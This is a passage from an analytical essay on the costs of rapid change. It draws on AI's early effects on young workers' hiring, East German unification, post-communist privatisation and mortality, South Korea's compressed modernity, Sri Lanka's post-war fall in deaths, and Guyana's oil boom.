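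Employers produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, and less through layoffs. This is almost the reverse of Lehr and Restrepo's model, where existing workers are trapped and newcomers start safely elsewhere. An occupation that shrinks by recruiting less usually spares the people who have already built their lives around it, but newcomers need other places to start. In the ADP firms, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 was about 2% lower than in November 2022, while every older group had grown. Some young workers may have found jobs at firms outside the sample.

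A shortage of junior jobs could also do damage later. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which people gain the skills for senior jobs by doing junior ones. When AI does the junior work and saves only a little money, fewer people choose careers that depend on experience, and the economy can produce less than before. The country would then not reach the end state it had wanted. In the model, though, any change a government made to help some people would hurt others.

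Brynjolfsson and colleagues called their findings descriptive and did not claim that AI had caused the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI were already on a somewhat different path before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys and when the researchers compare jobs that need similar levels of education. Other explanations also have weaknesses. Higher interest rates, for example, could have reduced hiring, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

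Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues studied a broader group of workers in *Labor, Despite AI* and found that those exposed to AI gained on average relative to those who were not, particularly in occupations where firms developed AI in-house instead of buying it. This is compatible with the ADP results, because experienced workers could be gaining while firms hire fewer beginners.

Korinek and colleagues noted that the muted effects so far could mean either that AI's influence on jobs will stay small or that the country is in the first years of a much larger change. Their three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. The decline so far, 11% in about three and a half years, is much slower than the halving of entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei warned of. At that pace, roughly 3% a year, halving them would take more than two decades.

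## What happened when communist countries changed systems quickly?

After 1989, East German employment fell by 35% in three years, according to Burda and Hunt. At the exit rates that Lehr and Restrepo inferred for American workers, fewer than one in ten workers would have moved to another kind of job in that time. The fall in young Americans' employment in AI-exposed jobs is mild by comparison, even if AI caused all of it.

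East Germany is also the closest historical match to the poor country that reaches China's income in ten years. Its people wanted what neighboring West Germany already had. They spoke the same language, and most of them could watch West German television.

### One country in eleven months

The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. In March 1990, 93% of East German voters took part in the country's first free election. An alliance led by the Christian Democrats, which promised quick unification and the West German currency, won 48% of the vote. The Social Democrats, who preferred a slower route, won 22%. Some of the civil-rights groups that had led the protests won 3%. Many of their members wanted a reformed but separate state.

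Voters therefore chose the speed as well as the goal, but neither they nor their leaders had a good idea of what the next few years would be like. On the day the currency changed, the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised on television that nobody would be worse off.

East Germany also had a practical reason to hurry, because a slower schedule might have sped up emigration. About 2% of the population moved west in 1989 and about as many again in 1990. Demonstrators chanted that if the Deutsche Mark did not come to them, they would go to it. Many early migrants feared that the border might close again, and fewer people left once people knew it would stay open.

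On 1 July 1990, the Deutsche Mark replaced the East German mark, trade barriers disappeared, and West German rules on business, tax and social insurance took effect. On 3 October, East Germany ceased to exist, and most of the remaining West German law came into force. A public agency, the Treuhandanstalt, took over about 8,500 state companies with some four million workers. By the end of 1994, it had sold or closed nearly all the companies.

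In the example country, income grows faster than institutions change. In East Germany the law changed first, and thousands of western judges and officials came to apply it, while the economy and people's habits took decades to follow. This seriously qualifies the claim that institutions can't speed up, because a society can copy institutions that another society has already developed far faster than it could develop its own. But a gap still opened in East Germany, with the institutions ahead of the economy and people's habits.

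### A depression with rising incomes

East Germany's industrial output fell by 35% in July 1990 alone. By December, goods production was less than half its 1989 level, according to *East Germany In From the Cold* (Akerlof, Rose and colleagues, 1991). Factories were making 37% as many bicycles and 27% as much pasta as a year earlier.

Currency unification had converted East German wages into Deutsche Marks at a rate of one to one. Eastern firms suddenly had to compete with western goods, and they cut their prices by almost half within weeks. Wages kept rising, and by October they were 42% higher than in early 1990. Labour became nearly three times as expensive in ten months, relative to the price of what workers made. Akerlof and colleagues used unpublished figures on what each large industrial group spent to earn one Deutsche Mark abroad. They calculated that only 8% of the workforce worked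 for firms that could cover even their day-to-day costs. Eastern firms also lost customers, because East Germans wanted the western products they had seen on television for years.

Opening a country to trade usually makes some industries shrink while others grow. In East Germany every industrial sector shrank, and by January 1991 job vacancies had fallen to about a seventh of their level a year earlier, so workers who lost their jobs had few other jobs nearby to move to. By February 1991, 9% of the workforce was unemployed and another 21% was on short time, typically working about half the normal hours.

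Trade unions argued that wages had to rise quickly to stop people from leaving for the West. Akerlof and colleagues tested this by asking several hundred East Germans about their plans. Of those not at university, 85% said that if they lost their job, they would wait for a secure one in the East at their old wage, typically for six months, even though they believed that western jobs paid more than twice as much. They were more likely to move west if they faced having no work at all. Higher wages would therefore cause more migration than they prevented, because they would destroy jobs. The sample was rough, since interviewers found many respondents in cafeterias and railway stations, and the survey recorded only intentions. Migration was also too slow to solve unemployment. At the 1989 rate, it would have taken more than eleven years to absorb the 2.6 million people who were out of work or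 on short time.

Akerlof and colleagues proposed paying employers up to 75% of their workers' wages, with the subsidy shrinking as eastern pay caught up with western pay. Keeping a person employed rather than unemployed would have saved the state 79% of that worker's former pay in benefits and lost taxes. A 75% subsidy would therefore have cost the state nothing for workers who would otherwise have been unemployed, though it would have wasted money on those who would have kept their jobs anyway. Like Lehr and Restrepo's temporary tax, the subsidy would have given workers time without postponing the larger change. The government did not adopt it, and critics feared that it would preserve inefficient firms.

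The depression is therefore weaker evidence against speed than it first appears. High wages caused much of it, and a fast unification with lower wages or large subsidies might have eliminated fewer jobs. But keeping wages low during a fast unification would have been politically hard, because once East Germans belonged to the same country as people in Hamburg, few politicians wanted to defend paying them half as much for long.

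Western money made up for much of the loss. In 1991, output per head in the East was 43% of the western level, according to Zank (2019), but western taxpayers sent net transfers worth roughly half of the East's output. Sinn (2002) estimated that by the late 1990s the average eastern household's real income was at least 90% of the western average, and its pension income was higher than in the West. Very few countries could count on a neighbour so rich and willing to pay. The example country would have to finance any compensation from its own growth.

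East Germans at first became less satisfied with life, even though their incomes rose. In a large German household survey, their average satisfaction fell by about half a point on a scale of 0 to 10 between mid-1990 and 1991, then took most of the decade to recover. Part of the fall was probably disappointment, since the 1990 interviews took place in June, when people were looking forward to the new currency. Dornbusch and Wolf (1992) observed that by early 1992 cynicism, "if not outright hostility", had replaced the initial support for the market economy.

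### The fall in births

Unemployment is a familiar harm, but it is much harder to say whether the fall in births was a harm at all. *East Germany Overtakes West Germany* (Goldstein and Kreyenfeld, 2010) reports that annual births in East Germany fell by 60%, and that the total fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at that year's birth rates) fell to 0.8 in 1992. That rate would probably have been the lowest ever recorded for a country if East Germany had still been one.

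Many researchers at the time saw the fall in birth rates as a sign of shock or social breakdown. Others thought young people were putting off children because they could now travel, study and choose careers. The timing supports the second explanation, at least for the start of the fall. Birth rates dropped almost exactly nine months after the Wall opened, so couples began conceiving fewer children in late 1989. The Independent reported that the mood in those weeks was euphoric and few people were worrying about the economy. The job losses came later and may explain why the rate kept falling.

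Arithmetic made the fall look worse than it was. East German women had their first child at about 22, and West German women at about 27. If mothers' average age at birth rises by *r* years each year, and women still have *C* children each over their lives, demographers expect the annual rate to be about

*observed rate = (1 − r) × C*

If the five-year shift takes ten years, *r* is 0.5 and the birth rate halves for a decade, even though no woman has fewer children. If it takes forty years, *r* is 0.125 and the rate falls by an eighth. Five years' worth of births are missing from the statistics either way, but only the fast change produces a generation so small that schools close for lack of pupils. In practice, East German women postponed some births and never had others. By 2008, the eastern rate had recovered to 1.4, the same as in the West, though the East was still poorer.

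Goldstein and Kreyenfeld also described how many researchers had wrongly expected East Germans' attitudes to converge quickly with western ones. In 2008, 50% of eastern mothers worked full time, compared with 19% of western mothers, and East Germans worried much less about whether this harmed their children. They had also become even less religious than they were under communism. The end state, *w(T)* in the earlier notation, was a mixture of East and West rather than a copy of West Germany. It was not quite what people had voted for, but most of them could still recognise it.

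Chevalier and Marie (2014), in *Which kids are born in a crisis?*, studied East Germans born between August 1990 and December 1993, whom they called the "Children of the Wall". These children had arrest rates at least 40% higher than those of older cohorts and of West Germans the same age, and the difference appeared as early as age six. By age 12, they were also 33% more likely to have repeated a school year than classmates conceived just before the Wall fell.

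Chevalier and Marie concluded that these children differed mainly because of who was having children at the time, rather than because stress before birth or in infancy had harmed them. Their older brothers and sisters, born in the stable years of communism, also had less education, took more risks and had worse relationships with their mothers. More educated women were more likely to postpone births when they worried about the economy, so a larger share of the mothers were young, single and less educated. In *Risky Moms, Risky Kids?* (2024), Chevalier and Marie added that mothers who were more willing to take risks were less likely to change their plans.

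The high arrest rate is therefore poor evidence that the transition damaged these children. It still created a problem for schools and police, who had no reason to expect a small generation to need more help than a large one. The evidence of damage is better for people who were already teenagers. Unification harmed the social and emotional skills of 13- and 14-year-olds more than those of 16- and 17-year-olds, and some of the effects lasted into adulthood.

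### Whose house, and whose secrets?

Unification also forced Germans to decide questions on which their ordinary judgments conflicted. Suppose a couple fled to the West in 1961 and the East German state took their house. In 1975 the state sold it to another family, who repaired the roof and raised their children there. Most people think that a stolen house still belongs to the original owners, but most also think that a family should not lose its home for a wrong it did not commit.

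The East and West German governments agreed in June 1990, less than four months before unification, that former owners would usually get their property back rather than money. There was an exception for people who had acquired the property honestly, but purchases after 18 October 1989, the day the East German leader Erich Honecker fell, generally did not qualify. People claimed roughly two million properties. Buyers hesitated to invest in land that somebody else might own, so parliament changed the rules in 1991 and 1992 to let promising investments go ahead and pay the former owners instead. Akerlof and colleagues thought these disputes explained only part of the delay in selling state firms, because most of the firms were losing money.

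The files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, posed an even less familiar problem. The Stasi had about 90,000 full-time employees and almost twice as many informers. The people it had watched wanted to know who had informed on them, but the files also contained other people's secrets, and some politicians feared that opening them would lead to revenge. Activists occupied the Stasi's headquarters in September 1990, partly because western officials wanted to move the files to an archive in the West. A law of December 1991 gave people the right to read their own files and learn the informers' names. One of the first readers, the campaigner Vera Wollenberger, found that her husband had been reporting on her.

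When Germany reunified, eastern law allowed a woman to end a pregnancy in the first twelve weeks, while western law required an approved reason. The negotiators could not agree on a single rule, so for several years which law applied depended on where a woman had the abortion. Parliament passed a law for the whole country in 1992, the Constitutional Court rejected much of it in 1993, and a compromise followed in 1995.

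The German unification treaty kept eastern certificates valid in the East and recognised them in the West if they were equivalent to western ones. Whether an engineer's training is equivalent is mostly a factual question, and the evidence was discouraging, since migrants to the West had high formal qualifications but were often unprepared for western technology. It is harder to decide what the country owed a fifty-year-old whose diploma had lost its value. The same question arises for the young man who trained to read X-rays.

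These cases support the premise that people in a transitional world can lack settled judgments, but they are much weaker evidence for the role of speed. The conflicts over houses and files came from replacing one political system with another, and they also arose in countries that took longer to respond. Poland never passed a general law on returning private property, and Poles were still fighting over secret police files in 2007, when their Constitutional Tribunal struck down parts of a new law on informers. Germany's hurried decision on the files has lasted much better. More than three million people have asked to see theirs, without the wave of revenge that some had feared. Speed did affect Germany's property law. Legislators had to choose a rule before they could see how it would work, and then had to correct it twice within two years.

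### How Germans see unification now

East Germans still endorse the goal of unification. An October 2026 poll for the broadcaster ARD found that they tended to see more advantages than disadvantages in it. dpa-AFX's *Umfrage* (2026) reports on a survey of the whole country, in which a majority called unification good fortune and few questioned it, though many still saw some distance between East and West. DW's *Where does Germany stand 35 years after reunification?* (2025) describes a wide gap even among people too young to have lived in a divided country.

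However, these answers compare unification with no unification, rather than fast unification with slow unification. Someone who lost a job at 50 in 1991 can be glad the Wall fell and still think the Treuhandanstalt sold the factory too quickly. The people who suffered most are also less likely to be alive to answer, since someone who was 50 in 1991 would be 85 now.

### Fast and slow reformers

To compare fast and slow reform, economists have looked at the other communist countries, which reformed at very different speeds. Freeing prices and selling state companies were separate decisions, so a country could do one quickly and the other slowly.

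| Country | Prices and trade | Large state firms | Fall in output from 1989 | Back to 1989 level | Male life expectancy in the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Freed almost at once, 1990 | Sold slowly | Just under a fifth | 1996 | Rose |
| Czech Republic | Freed quickly, 1991 | Mostly sold or given away by 1995 | About an eighth | About 2000 | Rose |
| Hungary | Freed gradually | Sold gradually | Just under a fifth | About 2000 | Fell by 1.5 years |
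| Russia | Mostly freed in 1992 | Mostly given away by 1994 | About 40% | About 2007 | Fell by about 7 years |
| Ukraine | Freed slowly | Sold slowly | About 60% | Not yet | Fell by about 5 years |

Defenders of fast reform usually begin with Poland and Ukraine. Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister behind the Polish programme, argued that the collapse of an old regime creates a short period in which the public will accept painful measures, and that a government that waits loses its chance. Slow reform can also create opponents. If a state frees the export price of oil but keeps the domestic price low, people with the right connections can buy oil at the domestic price and sell it at the export price, and they will then fight any attempt to complete the reform. Colombia's government had similar worries when it gave up its plan for gradual tariff cuts.

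Critics of fast reform start with Russia. Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, argued that a country should build courts and rules on competition before it privatizes its companies, because otherwise the new owners may find it easier to strip a firm's assets than to run it. Poland, the best-known success of "shock therapy", fits this argument too, since it freed prices in a day but took many years to sell its large companies. Ownership depends on law, which takes longer to establish than the few weeks in which prices can adjust.

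Neither side can explain the whole record by speed. Uzbekistan changed little, and its output fell by less than a fifth and recovered before Russia's, helped by exports of cotton and gold. China also reformed gradually and had no collapse, but most of its people worked on farms when reform began, and it kept its political system. The fast reformers in central Europe had lived under communism for less time, traded with rich neighbours and expected to join the European Union. The communist trading bloc and the Soviet Union also broke up in 1991, and factories that lost suppliers as a result, such as Ukrainian ones that had relied on Russia, were in trouble at any pace of reform.

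### Privatisation and men's deaths

The sharpest dispute about speed concerns deaths. Male premature mortality in Russia rose by 68%, from 1,113 deaths per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. This happened without a major war or famine. Latvia's rate rose by 63%.

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, attributed part of the rise in deaths to how quickly governments disposed of state companies. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They classed a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms to private owners within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to managers and workers. After adjusting for income, price and trade reforms and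 other differences, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in male mortality. It was also associated with a 56% rise in male unemployment, which they suggested might be one of the ways it raised mortality. Where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organisation, such as a church or trade union, they found no clear effect on deaths.

Earle and Gehlbach reanalysed the data in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010) and concluded that the link between mass privatisation and higher mortality was fragile. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they recoded mass privatisation to match the published definition, allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths, and adjusted for each country's long-term mortality trend. Any one of these changes weakened the link substantially,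 and any two removed it. When they combined a two-year delay with the trend adjustment, privatisation appeared to lower mortality. They also found no effect when they compared Russian regions, and little sign that privatisation had raised unemployment. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010) also challenged the original claim using the same data.

Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) replied that their critics had made biologically implausible assumptions and committed "data torture". They also complained that writers of both critical letters had received money from organisations that supported privatisation. The funding doesn't show who was right about the statistics. The objection to a delay has some merit, because a man who loses his job and starts drinking heavily can die in an accident the same month. Adjusting for trends could also hide a real effect if privatisation changed the trend. But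 the mismatch between the definition and the coding is a clear error if the critics described it correctly, and a finding that disappears after two reasonable changes is not strong evidence.

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effects of privatisation from those of everything else that happened in 1992. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) therefore compares towns within Russia that each depended on a single company. In ten towns, the company had transferred at least 90% of its shares to private owners within two years. In ten others, it had transferred less than half in any two-year period. The researchers matched the towns on features such as population, income, pollution and earlier mortality, then interviewed almost 14,000 residents about what had happened to their parents, siblings and partners.

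By the end of 1998, 10.6% of the men studied in the fast towns had died, compared with 9.3% in the slow towns. After adjusting for age, education, occupation, drinking and other differences, men's mortality was 13% higher in the fast towns, with a plausible range from 1% to 26%. The result for women was similar in size but too uncertain to rule out chance. Mortality did not differ between the towns from 1985 to 1991, before privatisation, or among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s. These checks make it less likely that the fast towns were simply unhealthier places.

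This is much better evidence than the comparison of countries, but it covers only twenty towns and relies on people's memories of events from twenty years earlier. Some slow towns may also have privatised less of their company by 1998, so the comparison may mix the speed of privatisation with the amount. Even if the 13% estimate is correct, it is only about a fifth of the rise in Russian male mortality. Azarova and colleagues denied that privatisation was the only cause.

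Alcohol is the main rival explanation for the surge in deaths in the early 1990s. Mikhail Gorbachev's government restricted alcohol from 1985 to 1988, and deaths fell sharply. *The Gorbachev anti-alcohol campaign and Russia's mortality crisis* argues that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the later surge. Most of the extra deaths were from alcohol-related causes and among working-age men, who drank the most. On this account, the transition was less deadly than it looks, because some of the men who died in the early 1990s would have died sooner without the campaign. Both explanations can be true, since losing a job can lead people to drink, and cheap vodka makes drinking easier.

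The experience of Poland and the Czech Republic makes it hard to blame speed in general. The World Bank's blog post *Mass privatization and mortality* repeated the point that Poland had shock therapy without Russia's rise in deaths. The Czechs also gave away their large companies quickly, and *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'* found that mortality in both countries fell fairly steadily through the 1990s. But fast privatisation did not bring mass unemployment in the Czech Republic, where employment fell by only 1% between 1989 and 1995.

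*Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2021) examined industrial job losses instead of privatisation. It found that, across 52 Hungarian and 514 Russian towns, male mortality was higher where industrial employment had fallen further. In Russia, job losses were also associated with more dangerous drinking, regardless of the price and availability of alcohol. Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia but had a much smaller rise in deaths. Scheiring and colleagues attributed the difference to Hungary's social and economic policies, which seem to have protected many of the men who lost their jobs.

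## What happened when development and health gains were compressed?

Post-communist reform was fast and took place as a political system collapsed, so it is hard to tell which caused the damage. South Korea, Sri Lanka and Guyana are simpler cases. Each was getting richer or healthier as it changed, and each achieved within years a gain that had taken generations in a country that developed earlier.

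| Gain | Earlier country | Later country | What changed more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person up about sevenfold | United States, about 120 years from 1820 | South Korea, 30 years from 1960 | Pensions and family duties |
| Life expectancy up from about 43 to 60 | England and Wales, about 55 years from the 1870s | Sri Lanka, 8 years from 1946 | Births |
| Total output up about fivefold | Norway, about 50 years from 1913 | Guyana, about 6 years from 2019 | Audits, statistics and power supply |

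The figures for the United States, South Korea and Norway follow Angus Maddison's estimates of historical incomes, which are rough for the early years.

### South Korea

From 1960 to 1990, South Korean income per person grew by almost 7% a year and life expectancy rose from about 55 to 72. That income growth was well under half the pace of Amodei's 20% scenario, even after allowing for population growth. Fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to about two by 1983. In England and Wales, a fall from nearly five to two took some sixty years.

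The sociologist Chang Kyung-sup calls this experience "compressed modernity". His *South Korea under Compressed Modernity* (2010) describes a society that changed extremely fast yet kept reinforcing the family as its centre. The state spent its money on industry and left families to pay for schooling, unemployment and old age. Young people were moving to the cities and having fewer children, so there were fewer relatives to share these costs. Family members also disagreed about what a family was for. A grandfather might expect obedience and support, his son might put everything into the children's exam results, and his granddaughter might want a marriage based on affection, or no marriage at all. These ideals had spread over several generations in Europe, but in South Korea members of the same family held them at the same time.

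In *The Logic of Compressed Modernity*, Chang argues that this kind of development led to problems including conflict between generations, overloaded families and exceptionally high suicide rates. Poverty among old people supports at least part of this account. In 2020, about 40% of South Koreans over 65 had less than half the median income, compared with 14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Korean figure was close to 50% in the early 2010s.

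Fast growth tends to produce this result through arithmetic. Suppose a worker saves a tenth of each year's pay for thirty years, and the savings keep up with prices but earn nothing more. If pay grows by 2% a year, the worker retires with savings worth about 2.3 years of final pay. If it grows by 7%, they are worth only 1.3 years, because much of the money was saved when pay was far lower. At that rate, wages double again in the first ten years of retirement.

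A public pension could have closed the gap, but the national scheme started only in 1988 and did not cover the whole workforce until 1999. People who turned 60 in 1988 had little chance to contribute. The scheme still came quickly compared with Britain's, which paid its first state pensions in 1909, after more than a century of industrialisation.

Many of these old people had spent their savings on their children's education and expected support in return. The example of the newly rich daughter was about what she owed her parents, and South Koreans changed their answer to that question within half a generation. In the statistics office's surveys, the share who thought families should look after aged parents fell from 71% in 2002 to 27% in 2018. Most of the others wanted families and the state to share the task. Welfare law was still based on the older view. From 2000, old people could be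 denied help under the main programme for the poor if their children earned enough to support them, even if the children sent nothing. The government removed most of that rule from basic living payments in 2021.

This supports premise 3, that fast change raises questions on which people lack settled judgments, better than the invented example did. The old answer stopped working before a new one replaced it, and people who had planned around the old one lost money. But this doesn't show that slower growth would have helped them. In 1990 only about 5% of South Koreans were over 65, so paying each of them a pension worth a fifth of average income would have cost about 1% of national output. South Korea could have afforded this without slowing its growth.

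Poverty in these statistics is also relative, and the figures leave out the value of homes, which many old South Koreans own. If incomes had grown since 1960 at the old American pace of about 1.6% a year, the average South Korean's income in 2010 would have been only a little over twice its 1960 level. Most people counted as poor in 2010 probably had higher incomes than that. With slower growth, the gap between old and young would have been smaller, largely because the young would have been much poorer.

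The suicide figures are more troubling because they measure an absolute loss. Among South Koreans over 65, the recorded rate rose from about 14 per 100,000 in 1990 to about 82 in 2010. Some of the increase may reflect better recording, since families and doctors had often hidden suicides. The increase also came after the fastest economic growth, which is consistent with harm that took time to build up, but the 1997 financial crisis happened in the same period.

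Taiwan grew almost as quickly as South Korea, but its suicide rate among old people in 2010 was less than half as high. China's overall suicide rate fell by more than half between the late 1990s and about 2010, when its economy was growing by around 10% a year. Most of that fall was in the countryside, where migration may have taken young women away from unhappy marriages and easily available pesticides. In South Korea, the rate among old people fell by half between 2010 and 2023, partly because of a ban on paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller. Pesticide suicides fell by about half between 2011 and 2013. The government also introduced a larger basic pension in 2014. Rapid change may have put old people at risk, but the number who died depended heavily on policies that a government could change in a few years.

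Low fertility fits the theory better. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 before recovering slightly, and Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong, whose economies also grew very quickly, have some of the lowest rates in the world. Chang and Song Min-young described South Korean women's position as "individualization without individualism". They argued that many women still value family life but avoid or delay marriage because it still carries heavy duties to husbands, children and in-laws. Women's jobs and education changed faster than the division of work at home.

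But Chile grew far more slowly, and by 2024 its fertility was also only slightly above one child per woman. South Korea's government added to the fall by campaigning for small families from the 1960s. It formally abandoned that policy in 1996, thirteen years after fertility had dropped below the level that keeps a population stable, and passed its main law to encourage births only in 2005. Policy clearly failed to keep up with a fast change. It is harder to decide whether fewer births are a harm, as it was in East Germany, because women may have the families they want or may have given up hope of them.

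In *Of families and modernities*, a review of Chang's 2010 book, Holzer noted that modern societies vary widely and that very few reject the goal of becoming modern. That variation is a reason not to attribute every Korean peculiarity to haste. South Korea was also poor, divided by war and under military rule for much of the period. Taiwan shared some of these conditions, so it is a more informative comparison than Britain. The comparison with Taiwan suggests that speed explains more of the fall in births than of the deaths among old people.

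### The fall in deaths after the Second World War

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, shows that health can improve much faster than income. In 1946 the government began spraying houses nationwide with the insecticide DDT to kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The death rate fell from about 20 per 1,000 people that year to about 14 in 1947. The same fall took England and Wales about thirty years, starting around 1880. By 1954 Sri Lankan life expectancy had risen from about 43 to 60.

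DDT was only one cause of the decline in deaths. Peter Newman credited malaria control with about 42% of the decline, while Ronald Gray put its share at 23%. Hospitals, clinics and subsidised food probably accounted for much of the rest. But deaths also fell quickly in many countries with very different governments, because they could all import drugs, vaccines and insecticides that richer countries had taken decades to develop. Acemoglu and Johnson described life expectancy in some relatively poor countries rising quickly from around 40 to over 60.

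Birth rates fell later than death rates. Even after five healthy years, parents could not know that their children would keep surviving. They also relied on their children for work and for support in old age, and customs about when to marry had formed when many children died. Few had modern contraception. Sri Lankan women still had more than five children each on average in the early 1950s, and the number did not approach two until the 1990s. In between, the population grew by as much as 2.8% a year. It rose from 6.7 million in 1946 to 12.7 million in 1971. Population growth in England and Wales never reached 2% a year during their own transition.

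A short calculation separates the effect of speed from the effect of the delay in births. Suppose the death rate falls by 10 per 1,000, and the birth rate falls by the same amount *L* years later. The population ends up larger than it would have been without the delay by a factor of

*e^(0.01 × L)*

If births follow the same downward path as deaths thirty years later, the population ends up about 35% larger, whether deaths fall in one year or over sixty. The speed of the fall affects the peak growth rate. If deaths fall at once, the population grows an extra 1% a year for thirty years. If they fall steadily over sixty years, the extra growth never exceeds 0.5% a year. As in the earlier model of slow institutions, the total gap over time is the same, but a faster change makes it wider at its peak, so schools and employers have to deal with more people at once.

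The children who survived because of the post-war improvements reached working age in the 1960s. Sri Lanka had expanded free schooling faster than its economy created jobs, and in April 1971 thousands of people, most in their late teens or twenties, joined an armed revolt. Many countries with similar age structures had no rebellion, so a large generation is not enough to cause one. Economic stagnation and the rebels' politics were probably more important. But the government had far more school-leavers to satisfy than if deaths had fallen more slowly.

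World population growth peaked in the 1960s at slightly over 2% a year, the fastest rate on record. This raised the question, new to most societies, of how far a government may go to stop people from having children. During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when India's government suspended many civil liberties, officials sterilised about eight million people in a single year, many of them under threats or other pressure. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980, although its fertility rate had already fallen from almost six births per woman to below three in the previous decade.

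These policies may be the most serious harm that followed from the gap between deaths and births. Many people who once supported compulsion now think it was wrong and unnecessary, but they reached that judgment too late. In Sri Lanka, birth rates fell without compulsion, as women spent longer in school and married later.

### Did longer lives make countries richer?

If healthier people work better, the economic gains from a sudden improvement in health might offset the costs of adjusting to it. Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) tested this in *Disease and Development*, using the health improvements that began in the 1940s. They could not just compare life expectancy with income, because rich countries can buy better health. They needed changes in health that were unrelated to how well a country's economy was doing.

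To find them, they calculated a "predicted mortality" for each country. In simplified form, it is

*M(t) = Σ [(1 − I(t)) × m + I(t) × f(t)]*

where the sum runs over fifteen infectious diseases, such as malaria, tuberculosis and pneumonia. For each disease, *m* is the country's death rate from it in 1940, and *f(t)* is the rate in the healthiest countries at time *t*. *I(t)* is 0 until the world has an effective way to fight the disease and 1 afterwards. A country with a lot of malaria in 1940 therefore has a large predicted improvement once DDT becomes available, however well or badly its economy is run.

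Predicted mortality had a large effect on life expectancy after 1940 and none before, which suggests that the method worked. Acemoglu and Johnson estimated that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased population by 1.7 to 2% but had a much smaller effect on total output. In their main estimates, each 1% rise in life expectancy reduced income per person by around 1.3%, and they concluded that there was no evidence that longer lives had raised it.

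A rise in life expectancy from 43 to 60, like Sri Lanka's, would on these estimates eventually make the population 75 to 95% larger than it would otherwise have been. More people would then share the same farmland, roads and machines. In a standard economic model where labour earns two-thirds of national income, 75% more workers with no more land or capital would each produce about 17% less. Investment can make up for much of this, but only over time, so the loss depends partly on how fast the population grows.

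David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink argued in 2014 that longer lives had appeared to reduce economic growth because the analysis left out how healthy each country was in 1940. Suppose life expectancy rises from 60 to 70 in one country and from 40 to 60 in another, and the first country's economy grows faster. The second country's larger health gain may have held it back, or the first may have grown faster because its people were healthier and better educated to begin with. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because the countries with the worst health in 1940 nearly always had the largest later gains. The main sample also has only 47 countries. Once Bloom and colleagues allowed for initial health, they no longer found that longer lives reduced growth.

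In their reply, Acemoglu and Johnson added data going back to 1900 and allowed initial health to affect growth after a delay. They still found that life expectancy had no positive effect on income per person, or on income per person of working age, over 40 or 60 years. The working-age result weakens the objection that the extra people were children who had not yet started work.

Studies of individuals are more encouraging about health than these comparisons of countries. Adrienne Lucas found that girls in the parts of Sri Lanka and Paraguay that had suffered most from malaria gained more schooling after the campaigns against it. Both findings can be right, because a girl without malaria may learn and earn more while her country has more people for each acre and school desk.

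The dispute only partly settles the question of speed, because all the countries received the new treatments within about two decades. Any country with a large improvement therefore also had a fast one, and the comparison cannot show what would have happened if the same improvement had taken sixty years. It does undermine the hope that a fast gain in health always produces enough income to pay for its side effects.

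### What a slower fall in deaths would have meant

Sri Lanka's death rate fell from 20 to 10 per 1,000 in eight years, while a similar improvement in life expectancy took 55 years in England and Wales. If Sri Lanka's decline had also taken 55 years, about 1.6 million more people would have died over that period, assuming for simplicity a constant population of 7 million. Many would have been small children. The slower decline would have lowered the peak in population growth and allowed more time to build schools, but no plausible estimate of those benefits comes close to justifying the deaths.

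Income per person is also a misleading measure here. Take a family of four that lives on $4,000 a year. If a baby who would have died of malaria survives, the family has $800 per person instead of $1,000. Its average income has fallen by a fifth, but few people would say that this alone made the parents worse off. Much of the apparent loss from faster population growth came from counting people who would otherwise not have been alive. Even in the 2006 version of the study, which estimated that population rose 1.5% for each 1% increase in life expectancy, Acemoglu and Johnson thought the results confirmed that global health campaigns could be highly effective. They doubted only that poor health was the root cause of some nations' poverty.

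Offering contraception and keeping girls in school could have reduced the strain by bringing birth rates down sooner, without slowing the fall in deaths. In the calculation above, cutting the delay before births fall from thirty years to ten reduces the extra population from 35% to about 11%. A gradual approach is therefore hard to defend when the endorsed goal is saving lives, unless the fast method itself kills people or a slower start prevents a worse disaster later.

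Speed did create one medical risk. Sri Lanka had so few malaria cases by 1963, only 17, that it stopped most spraying, and at the end of the decade an epidemic infected hundreds of thousands of people. The imported spraying method had worked before the country had a lasting system for detecting the disease's return. But the country needed more years of monitoring, not a slower start in 1946.

### Guyana's oil boom

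Guyana, then the colony of British Guiana, also drove malaria from its coast with DDT in the late 1940s. Seventy years later it became one of the few countries to grow faster than the rate in Amodei's scenario. ExxonMobil found oil offshore in 2015 and began production at the end of 2019. The International Monetary Fund's yearly review, *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), reports that the economy then grew by an average of 47% a year from 2022 to 2024, the fastest rate in the world. Output per person reached about $31,000 in 2024. *Guyana set to remain Caribbean's fastest-growing economy* (2026), from Guyana's Department of Public Information, reports growth of 19.3% in 2025 and a forecast of 16.2% for 2026.

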